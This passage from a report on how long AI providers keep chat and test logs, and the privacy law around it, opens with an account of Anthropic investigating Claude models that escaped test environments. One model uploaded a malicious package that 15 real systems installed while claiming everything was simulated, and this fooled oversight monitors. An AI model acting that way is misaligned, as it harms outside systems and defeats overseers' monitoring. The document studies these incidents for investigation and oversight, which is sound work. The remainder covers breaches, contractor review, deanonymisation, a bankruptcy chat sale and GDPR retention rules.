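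In its first search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The missing set contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. Software selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

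Anthropic had kept these records for months without reading most of them. It admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterward. It has since added a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test and alerts a person. Better monitoring might have caught the break-ins within hours, which would have made long storage less important for discovering them.

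Long storage also let Anthropic correct its own explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, in which the models had wrongly but perhaps reasonably believed that everything they encountered was simulated. By September it also blamed the models for interpreting the evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing the task recklessly.

Much of the evidence comes from a run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it. The transcript records nearly 1,900 actions. Anthropic showed the result of each tool call separately to fresh copies of the same model, which classified 79% of them as signs of a real system. During the run, the model's output had clearly identified such signs in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. So the model could recognise the evidence but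 mostly didn't during the task.

The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and edited what it had just read. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that the target might be real, but had no significant effect on what it did. When they inserted an explicit statement that the connected machine was on the public internet, the model stopped trying to upload the package by the original route. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.

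Anthropic needed the complete sequence, the tool results, the model's reasoning and the model itself to run these experiments; scores and metadata would not have been enough. Network logs might have shown that a supposedly sealed test was exchanging data with the outside world, but not why the model kept going. The transcripts Anthropic exports to business customers omit the model's reasoning, so a customer whose agent misbehaved in this way would find it harder to explain why.

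If Anthropic had kept only a monitor's score, that score could even have misled the investigators by indicating no problem. Some of the company's newer monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them. The model's repeated claims that everything was simulated had misled the monitors too.

Independent investigators want the same material. METR's requests, listed in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, include complete transcripts or test environments and the ability to run the models involved. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so Anthropic has to preserve more than the few runs that went wrong.

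Keeping test logs poses little privacy risk compared with keeping users' chats, because the scenarios are mostly fictional and no user confided anything to the model. There is still some risk, since a model that enters a real system can copy real people's data into the transcript. Anthropic initially held back most of the incident transcripts to protect the organisations involved. But a company can restrict access to such passages and keep the rest for years. The four incidents are a strong reason for a company to keep logs of its own tests for a long time, but they provide almost no reason to keep what its customers type for that long.

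### How long the evidence had to survive

The discovery lag is the time between harmful conduct and the moment someone starts to investigate it. It is often more than 30 days in these cases:

| Case | Discovery lag | Who held the decisive copy | Effect of deleting all text after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, first account | OpenAI reviewed it by June 2025; the police investigation came more than seven months later | OpenAI | The text would have been gone before the shooting |
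| Tumbler Ridge, second account | Unknown, as OpenAI has not published the dates of use | OpenAI | Anything from before mid-January would have been gone |
| Raine | More than three months from the first flagged messages to the father's search | OpenAI; the family reached it through Adam's phone | Anything from before mid-March would have been gone |
| Claude, incidents found in July | About three to four months for the earliest | Anthropic | At least the April transcripts would have been gone |
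| Claude, incident found in August | Six to eight months | Anthropic | The transcript would have been gone |

The last column is based on a rule with no exceptions, which is stricter than the policies at OpenAI and Anthropic. An exception for flagged text would have preserved the first Tumbler Ridge account and the flagged messages in the Raine case, but not necessarily the unflagged replies and conversations around those messages. It would not have preserved Claude's test runs, because Anthropic didn't flag them until it searched for them.

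Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. This is sensible as long as someone notices the problem before the default period ends. They also suggest longer storage from the start where an agent handles money or has access to a user's accounts. An attacker who plants false information in an agent's memory a little at a time may go unnoticed for much longer than a month. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even the six-month minimum that EU law sets for some AI systems' logs could end before such an attack is discovered. Claude's January break-in went unnoticed for at least six months, although nobody was trying to hide it.

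These five lags can't be used to estimate an average. Some investigations start much sooner. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. Other investigations never start because the log is gone, and those incidents don't produce detailed public accounts. The published cases therefore probably leave out some of the longest lags.

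Ezell and colleagues accept that a fuller investigation may be impossible under zero data retention. They suggest limiting zero-retention contracts to carefully vetted customers, which could at least reduce misuse. Vetting does less to prevent accidents, since a trustworthy customer's agent can still malfunction, and the customer's own logs may then be the only way to find out why.

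## What stored conversations expose people to

An intruder, a contractor or the buyer of a bankrupt provider can read the same text an investigator would need. The damage depends partly on what people have written, which researchers have measured in two different ways.

### How much sensitive material chats contain

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts by topic. They found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. ChatGPT's users were sending roughly 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so that share would be nearly 48 million messages a day. The sample left out chats that users had deleted and people who had opted out of training, so it may well have missed some of the more sensitive conversations.

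Personal details often appear in chats about other subjects, so sorting conversations by topic misses them. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) found personally identifying information in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests in WildChat. This public dataset contains conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats. Someone who pastes in a letter to translate also shares any names and addresses in it, which often belong to other people.

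The same researchers found that software for detecting names and addresses misses much of what users would least want published, such as detailed sexual preferences and drug habits. WildChat's users had agreed to share their chats, so they may have been more careful than people who think their chats are private.

### Breaches and open databases

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. According to *Wiz Research Uncovers Exposed DeepSeek Database* (2025), it held more than a million log entries, including plain-text chats and secret keys to DeepSeek's own systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz contacted it. The entries went back only about three weeks, so a 30-day retention window would not have deleted any of them.

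A year later, a researcher got into the misconfigured database of Chat & Ask AI, a phone app that passes users' questions to other companies' models. He could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million people, as 404 Media reported in *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* (2026). Some users had asked the app how to kill themselves painlessly. The app stored its own copies of the messages, so they would have been exposed even if the model companies had deleted theirs.

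Some leaks expose data from current use rather than old logs. During an outage on 20 March 2023, a ChatGPT bug exposed payment-related and other personal information of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active in a nine-hour window, according to CMSWire's *openai faces lawsuit over stealing millions of personal consumer data*. The same bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Because it affected people who were using the service at the time, a shorter retention window would have made little difference.

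In a May 2026 class action, Saje Lim alleges that code from Meta and Google on OpenAI's website passed ChatGPT queries to the two companies without users' consent (Top Class Actions, 2026). If that is true, the companies received the queries when users typed them, and OpenAI could not have retrieved them by deleting its own copies.

### Chats that users published by accident

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a web link to it. In the summer of 2025, a checkbox also let search engines list the linked page. *Google is indexing ChatGPT conversations, potentially exposing sensitive user data* (Stokel-Walker, 2025) found about 4,500 such conversations through Google. OpenAI removed the checkbox within days and asked search engines to drop the pages, but a researcher had already collected nearly 100,000 of them.

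The share button in Grok, xAI's chatbot, put the user's conversation on a web page that search engines could list, without warning the user. Martin and Baker-White (2025) reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Published Hundreds of Thousands of Grok Chatbot Conversations* that Google had indexed more than 370,000 of these conversations.

ChatGPT's users had at least ticked a box, so arguably they published the chats themselves, though many probably thought they were sending a link to one friend. A shared page is a separate copy, so deleting ordinary logs after 30 days doesn't remove it unless the provider applies the same rule to links. Even then, the provider can't delete copies that strangers have downloaded.

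### Contractors who read chats

OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers, under the internal name Project Lily. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) drew on leaked documents and on real prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information. The reviewers may get whole conversations. Their job is to improve the model, for example by making it less inclined to flatter users, so they may read chats that don't look dangerous.

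The reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the text through a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. According to OpenAI's documentation, the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Reviewers can also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes includes what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live.

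Two users filed a proposed class action that September. They allege that OpenAI misled them about their privacy, because "strangers" at outside firms review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The figure of "millions" comes from the plaintiffs, and no court has ruled on it.

OpenAI said it tries to remove personal information before anyone reads a prompt, but acknowledged that sensitive details can still get through. 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats. OpenAI did not answer until after publication, when it pointed to a help page. One person who works with the prompts told 404 Media they doubted that users knew, saying, "I don't think they would imagine some contractor somewhere."

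Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use human reviewers. Anthropic does so for users who have turned on the relevant setting, and says it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. A similar notice from OpenAI would address part of the complaint against it, but wouldn't make the text any less revealing.

### Why a conversation without names can still identify someone

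Details in a conversation can together identify a user even if none of them is a name. Suppose a user mentions living in a town of 100,000 people. If the user also mentions a lesson plan, and one resident in a hundred is a teacher, about 1,000 people remain. If the user mentions having twins, and one in fifty of those teachers has them, 20 remain. If the user then mentions a chronic illness that affects one person in fifty, the expected number falls below one, so the user is probably the only match. A filter that removed all of these details would leave little worth reading.

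This arithmetic assumes that the facts are independent, which real facts rarely are. It also assumes that somebody can look up who has twins and who is ill. Until recently, the main protection was that this lookup took a person hours, but language models with web search now do much of it.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tested this on interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. An AI interviewer had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they use AI at work. Li gave 24 of the scientists' interviews to widely available models that could search the web. The models linked six interviews (25%) to specific published papers, which revealed the papers' authors and, in some cases, which author had been interviewed.

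Scientists are easy targets because they describe their research to the interviewer and then publish it under their own names. Six is also only about 5% of all 125, so 25% would be far too high for ordinary users. But each participant gave one interview, on a work topic, knowing that Anthropic might publish it, while a ChatGPT history can cover years of someone's health, job and marriage.

More text makes a person easier to identify, particularly when there is a second source to compare it with. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) had models match pseudonymous accounts with other text by or about the same people. In the best case, the method found 68% of the true matches, compared with almost none for older techniques, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were correct.

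A provider can protect people by unlinking their conversations from one another as well as by deleting names. An outsider then has to identify the user from a single chat. The memory summary in Project Lily weakens this protection because it adds facts from earlier conversations to the one under review. However, unlinking conversations also prevents the provider from detecting an attack spread over several of them.

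### A new owner: Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including some that pose as therapists and doctors. The company behind it filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and set out to sell all or nearly all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Those assets include users' chats.

The sale of Character.AI chats covers more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the 42 attorneys general who oppose it. They say that each chat is linked to a user's profile and that the data includes network addresses and the risk scores the company gave to users it had flagged (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Sale*, 2026). A classifier's risk score for someone, accurate or not, can therefore pass to the new owner along with the conversation.

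Character.AI users had reason to think that their conversations would stay private. When they asked the chatbot about this, it told them that it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, quoted this answer in a court filing and called the company's written privacy policy "ambiguous" (Smalley 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). In tests by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me" (Jones 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The company argues that its policy already permits it to transfer the conversations to a buyer.

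The proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, first agreed to pay $10 million on the condition that a court order allow the chats to be transferred without further consent from users (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). After an auction on 1 December, Character.ai chose the same buyer at a higher price. The bid is worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026).

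Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that the buyer will keep the service running and that the chats must move so that users can still open them. It has also excluded the accounts of users under 18 from the transfer.

The company has a point, since many users would be upset to lose characters they have talked to for years, and a buyer that runs the service needs its data more than an advertiser would. But continuity only requires moving the chats of people who want to continue. The company could ask users first, although many would never reply and the business would be worth less. Excluding minors also depends on the company knowing users' ages, so the data that moves may include chats from children who gave false birth dates.

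According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the judge at first only encouraged the company to consider an independent privacy expert. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) describes an announcement by North Carolina's attorney general that the court had made this compulsory by the end of November, requiring an ombudsman to examine any deal that involves users' data. The ombudsman advises the judge, who makes the decision. The court has scheduled the sale hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026, and the company expects to complete the deal around the end of the month if the judge approves it.

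The court can still restrict or block the transfer in this case, so it goes too far to call bankruptcy a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", as Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did in a remark quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*. But users now depend on a judge to limit a sale they never expected, and a provider that had already deleted old chats would have had less to sell.

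The chats in dormant accounts were probably the easiest for Character.AI to delete. The US Trustee counted 12 million monthly users worldwide, far fewer than the 21 million US accounts. Even if every active user were American and had only one account, about nine million accounts would be dormant. Character.AI could have warned people who had stopped using the service and then deleted their chats, without taking anything from those who still wanted them.

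### Do people hold back when they expect a record?

The best-known measurements of surveillance's chilling effect come from web browsing, before chatbots were common. Penney's *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016) compared visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all of them legal to read, before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US government. Views fell suddenly by nearly 30%, and the later trend was also lower than before.

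Penney's result shows a change in behaviour, but other events in the news could have contributed to it. The result also concerns surveillance by a government, which can imprison readers. Someone who learns that a company keeps chats for 30 days may react much less strongly, or more strongly because a chat reveals more than a page view.

The evidence about chatbots is thinner and mostly consists of what people say they do. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 chatbot users. Some left out or altered personal details, while others accepted the risk because the answers were useful. Many misunderstood what happened to their data. Nineteen interviews can't show how many people hold back or how much help they miss by doing so.

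Character.AI's users spent an average of about two hours a day on the service, according to the US Trustee's filing, which doesn't suggest that they were generally cautious. But a chatbot had told some of them that nobody else would see what they wrote, and people can only hold back from readers they know about. If providers described storage and human review more clearly, users might well censor themselves more, and those who stopped writing about suicide or abuse could be the ones who most needed an answer. That harm would come from the storage and review themselves, and providers shouldn't treat it as a reason to keep quiet about them.

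### What a shorter window changes

If traffic is constant, a provider that has kept everything for three years has about 36 times as much text to lose in a break-in as one that deletes everything after 30 days. A shorter window doesn't make a break-in less likely, and it reduces the amount of text exposed more than the number of people. Anyone who uses a chatbot every week will still have conversations in the 30-day store, but fewer of them.

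The risk of a leak or misuse also grows with the number of people who can read the chats. Suppose each person with access has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking or misusing a chat in a given year. With ten readers, the chance of at least one incident that year is about 1%. With 500, it is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but the chance rises steeply with the number of readers at any plausible rate.

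| Route | Effect of a longer window | Effect of more readers | What 30-day deletion leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in or open database | More text about each person | More passwords to steal | The latest month |
| Contractor review | More chats to choose from | More chances of a leak | Chats already copied for review |
| Sale of the provider | More text to transfer | Little | The latest month, and saved histories if the rule exempts them |
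| Shared link | Little, as the link is a separate copy | None | The page and any downloaded copies |
| Live bug or website code | Little | None | Whatever people type at the time |

A longer window also exposes more text to lawsuits and police demands.

Saved histories are exempt from the 30-day limit on safety logs, so where saved chats stay until the user deletes them, years of the same conversations may remain in another database. A provider can truthfully advertise the 30-day limit while still storing almost all the conversations that could be exposed.

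### Few flagged accounts, and a record of every review

A provider can answer much of this by pointing out that its safety staff open very few accounts, only after a flag, and that the system records who opened what. This is a good answer for safety review, because most users will never have a chat opened for that reason, and employees are less tempted to look up a neighbour when they know the system records each visit.

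Requiring a flag before a chat is reviewed doesn't restrict contractors who read chats to improve the model, since they don't need a flag. It also doesn't stop intruders or buyers, who get all the stored chats. Even when only a small share of accounts is reviewed, many people can be affected. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so reviewing one account in a thousand would mean opening more than 900,000 accounts.

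Flagged accounts are not a random sample. A classifier for self-harm, violence or sexual material will flag people in distress and people writing about abuse along with dangerous users, so its false positives are likely to involve unusually private chats. Reviewing flagged accounts therefore exposes more of what people would want to hide than reviewing the same number of accounts chosen at random.

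Access records help mainly after something has gone wrong. They can show which employee opened a chat, but not whether that person photographed the screen. Real prompts from Project Lily reached a journalist, regardless of any records OpenAI kept of who had read them. A provider that relies on access records to protect privacy should at least publish how many accounts its staff and contractors open each year, with separate figures for safety review and training.

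## What data protection law forbids and what record-keeping law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not set a fixed period for keeping chats. A company that offers its service to people in the EU, even from abroad, must determine how long it needs the text for its purpose and be able to justify that period. Other laws set minimum retention periods for particular records, but few of these cover the text of ordinary chats, which limits conflict with the GDPR.

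### The GDPR's principles

Under purpose limitation, a company must collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and must not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. A provider that stores chats to catch attackers can't assume it may also train a model on them. Data minimisation means holding only what the purpose requires, so a provider that can serve its purpose with a classifier score shouldn't keep the text. Storage limitation means that once the purpose no longer requires the data, the company must delete it or remove everything that could identify a person. Removing names from chats will often not be enough, judging by Li's experiment with scientists' interviews.

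The EU's Court of Justice applied these principles in 2022 to Digi, a Hungarian telecom company. Digi had copied customers' records into a test database to fix a technical fault, and the copy was still there well over a year later when a hacker accessed it. The court accepted that fixing the fault could be compatible with Digi's original reason for collecting the records, but held that a company may not keep such a copy for longer than the tests require. An AI company faces the same limit when an engineer copies chats to investigate a bug.

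Every use of personal data also needs one of six legal bases. Consent works badly for misuse detection because attackers would refuse it. A legal duty to store data counts only if it comes from the law of the EU or a member state, so an American or Indian storage rule isn't enough by itself. The main remaining basis is "legitimate interest", which lets a company process data without asking if the processing passes a test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) coordinates the national authorities. Its *Guidelines 1/2024* (2024), in the version adopted for public consultation, advise companies to treat this basis neither as a last resort nor as an automatic choice.

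A provider can't avoid the test by relying on its contract with a business customer. If it keeps the customer's chats for its own misuse detection, it decides why they are stored, so it will probably be responsible for that storage under European law, even if the contract describes it as only a processor.

### The legitimate-interest test, applied to unflagged chats

Suppose that a provider wants to keep every chat its classifiers have *not* flagged, in order to find attackers who spread their work over many conversations. It considers keeping them for 30 days, and then for two years. Before it starts, it has to carry out what the Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls a legitimate interests assessment. The Commission is Ireland's regulator and the lead authority in the EU for OpenAI. The assessment has three steps, which the law firm Morgan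 Lewis' *GDPR* (2024) sets out:

1. Interest. The company, or someone else, must be pursuing a legitimate interest.
2. Necessity. The company must need the personal data to pursue it.
3. Balance. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not override the company's interest.

An interest counts as legitimate only if it is lawful, precisely described, real and present, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *New EDPB guidelines on legitimate interest open for comment*. "Finding accounts that divide a break-in between several conversations" is precise enough, though "improving safety" would be too vague. The espionage and extortion cases that Anthropic has published show that the threat is real, and the GDPR's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples of legitimate interests. The provider should pass this step however long it chooses to keep logs.

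Necessity is harder to establish, because the provider must show that it couldn't reasonably achieve the same result with something less intrusive, and there are several possible alternatives. One is to keep scores and metadata for everyone and text for nobody. In the worked example earlier, however, counting flags left reviewers with about 155 innocent accounts for each attacker and no text to tell them apart, which is a decent argument for keeping some recent text.

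The provider could also start storing an account's text only after the account collects a certain number of flags. With the flag rates from that example, starting at the first flag would leave few people's chats unstored, because most ordinary users have at least one flag by their hundredth request. If storage started at the third flag, the provider would by the hundredth request be storing text from 99.8% of attackers but only 32% of ordinary users. It would lose whatever an attacker wrote before the third flag. To justify storing everyone's text instead, it would have to show that this earlier text matters enough to store the chats of the other 68%. No provider has published a comparison of the two approaches that would settle this. Since the GDPR puts the burden of proof on the company, a provider that hasn't run the comparison on its own traffic is legally exposed even if it keeps everyone's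 text for only 30 days.

If the provider kept chats for two years instead of one month, it would store about 24 times as much text and would have to justify the extra 23 months separately. The best evidence would be cases in which it caught attackers only by reading unflagged chats more than a month old. Investigations that began many months after the event, such as the one in Tumbler Ridge, aren't evidence for keeping chats longer to detect misuse, because reconstructing a crime is a different purpose and requires its own assessment.

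The Court of Justice has rejected a long retention period where it might have accepted a shorter one. The German credit agency SCHUFA kept records of people's discharge from insolvency for three years, although the public register deleted the same entries after six months. In 2023 the court held that SCHUFA couldn't keep them longer than the register did. The public register made that case easier than one about chats would be, but the court examined the number of months instead of deferring to the industry's view of what was useful.

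Most companies fail at the balancing step, according to PPC Land's *EDPB's damning digest*, an article on a collection of national decisions that the EDPB (2026) published. The outcome of that step depends largely on what an average user would reasonably expect.

Privacy World's *Balancing the Scales* (2024) reports the EDPB's warning that security measures can involve extensive and intrusive analysis of messages and metadata, which affects the balance between a provider's interests and its users' rights. A provider has an arguable case for keeping deleted chats for 30 days if it tells users plainly, doesn't use the chats for training, lets staff open one only after a specific trigger, and deletes the rest automatically. Keeping them for two years probably isn't defensible, because few people who press "delete" expect the text to survive that long, and the larger store exposes them to theft,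 sale and lawsuits for longer. No published European decision appears to settle either period.

### Chats about health, sex, religion and politics

Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from processing data about a person's health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few other matters unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole data set under the ban if the company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, as happens when it stores everyone's chats.

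In a decision announced on 17 November 2026 (*L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*), Belgium's Autorité de protection des données distinguished between ordinary and sensitive conversations on an app for building personalised chatbots. It accepted that the company could train on ordinary conversations under legitimate interest, because users could reasonably expect this and the company had safeguards. For sensitive conversations, the company needed explicit consent, which it didn't have. It has four months to comply or pay up to €2,000 a day, and the parties can appeal.

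The decision concerns training, so it doesn't settle whether providers may keep safety logs. Detecting misuse is a stronger purpose than improving chatbot replies, but the exceptions fit it poorly. Attackers won't consent, the exception for legal claims hardly covers millions of chats that nobody is suing over, and the one for substantial public interest needs a basis in EU or national law. A provider might argue that it isn't looking for sensitive data and should be responsible only for what it can realistically control, as the court has allowed for search engines. But according to Europrivacy (2026), the EDPB says in 2026 draft guidelines that Article 9 has no general exemption and that each case needs its own assessment.

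This is the weakest point in the legal case for storing everyone's text, whether for 30 days or two years. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) described them.

### The right to erasure

A user can demand erasure when the company no longer needs the data, has processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the user has since withdrawn. A user can also object to storage based on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop storing the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the user's.

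The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a duty under EU or national law, to protect freedom of expression, to serve certain public-health and research purposes, or to bring or defend legal claims. A provider that has banned an account for planning an attack can therefore often refuse to erase the evidence. It would struggle to justify refusing a user whose chats nobody has flagged.

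Companies normally have one month to respond to a request. If the provider deletes logs after 30 days, the relevant log will usually be gone by then, which avoids many individual disputes. Keeping logs for two years would require the provider to be able to find one person's text in the safety store and to justify each refusal.

### What regulators have decided about chatbots

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million in late 2024. This is the best-known European decision on a chatbot, but it no longer stands. The fine was the first for generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis and had told users too little. It also faulted OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023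 bug to it, lacking age checks and not running an information campaign. None of these charges concerned how long OpenAI kept chats.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU base takes the lead in cross-border cases. Ireland recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before then. The court held instead that the Garante should have transferred the case to Ireland. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that other European authorities had transferred theirs.

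Ireland's Data Protection Commission is now responsible for the questions about OpenAI's conduct. It describes its supervision of AI products as a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence a product's design before launch. That may improve products, but it gives other companies fewer public rulings to follow.

The most detailed 2026 findings on retention come from four Canadian regulators, who examined how OpenAI had developed and launched the models behind early ChatGPT. They found that OpenAI had released the models without a finished retention policy and had no deletion schedule for text collected from the web, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

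OpenAI told the regulators that when a user deleted an account or turned off chat history, it deleted the conversations within 30 days, with exceptions for fraud, legal and similar purposes. It kept chats used for training for up to three years, after filtering out personal identifiers and unlinking them from accounts. The regulators objected mainly to the missing policy, the open-ended storage of web data and the lack of documents proving that OpenAI reviewed its practices. They didn't declare either retention period too long.

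OpenAI has since adopted a formal policy and a schedule for customer data. The federal regulator considered the complaint conditionally resolved, but Quebec's regulator did not. The Quebec regulator held that when OpenAI collects users' data, it must specifically tell them about purposes such as keeping old datasets as a scientific record, and should otherwise anonymise the data once the original purpose has ended. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada also notes that Canadian principles call for minimum as well as maximum retention periods, partly so that people have time to ask what a company holds about them.

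European regulators do fine companies over retention in more ordinary settings. In May 2026, Belgium's authority fined a technology company about €177,000 in a case about keeping a former outside worker's mailbox, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Belgium* (2026). An employer that keeps a departed worker's chatbot history would probably face similar questions.

### The EU court's rulings on telecom data

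The Court of Justice has considered mass storage most thoroughly in cases about phone and internet records. A 2006 EU directive made telecom companies keep metadata on everyone's communications for six months to two years so that the police could use it. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck the directive down because it covered people with no connection to crime and put too few limits on access. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), it held that member states couldn't impose similar general storage through their own laws.

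*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) still allows governments to order general storage for a limited time when the country faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. To fight serious crime, they may order storage targeted at particular groups or places, general storage of the IP addresses people connect from, and a quick freeze of existing data. In *SpaceNet* (2022), the court rejected a German law requiring general storage, even though the law required only ten weeks' storage for most traffic data and four for location data.

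These rulings concern laws that force companies to store data for the authorities, so they don't forbid a provider from keeping logs voluntarily. Such a provider stores chats to protect its own service, and its users can go elsewhere. The rulings would apply much more directly if a government ordered providers to keep every chat for the police.

Some of the reasoning also applies here, because courts must interpret the GDPR in light of the same rights to privacy and data protection. In 2014 the court found that the directive left the core of the right to privacy intact, partly because it did not allow anyone to learn the content of communications, whereas a chat log is mostly content. *SpaceNet* also makes it risky for a provider to rely on a short retention period alone. The storage that the court allowed resembles a tiered policy for chats: limited metadata for everyone, text for accounts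 under specific suspicion, and a freeze on deletion when a particular case requires one.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or that banks use to assess credit. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26(6) requires the same of organisations that use the systems. Both periods apply unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

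A company that builds a tool for screening job applicants on top of a general-purpose chatbot can become the provider of a high-risk system, and then has to keep the logs. The chatbot itself isn't high-risk merely because it could give hiring advice.

The Act requires records of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies what the records must contain, including some input data, only for certain biometric identification systems. A hiring tool might meet the requirement by recording the time, model version, candidate's reference number and result, although an investigator might well want the text too.

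These duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved their start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, but within 10 days if someone has died and within 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must separately document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A provider needs evidence to write these reports, so it should preserve the relevant chats once it knows of an incident, but this doesn't require storing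 everyone's chats in advance.

### Duties in the United States

Under US federal law, an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The provider must then preserve the contents of the report for one year (90 days before Congress extended the period in 2024). It must also preserve related files that are reasonably accessible and give context, which could include the surrounding chat. The law does not require providers to search for such material, so it gives them no reason to store unreported conversations.

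A government body can also ask a provider to preserve its existing records about a case for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. Some industries have their own record-keeping rules. Securities brokers must keep communications about their business for three years, and if an employee's exchange with a chatbot counts as a business communication, the firm must keep the full text.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Neither law requires developers to store users' chats.

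The two states' laws on companion chatbots don't require operators to keep conversation logs either. Both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, California's SB 243 also requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the report can't include personal information. An operator can meet this reporting duty by counting referrals, without keeping the conversations. But SB 243 also lets injured users sue, which gives operators a reason to keep proof of how they responded.

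California's general privacy law, by contrast, forbids businesses from keeping personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary. It also requires them to disclose how long they intend to keep each category of personal information, or how they decide.

### China and India

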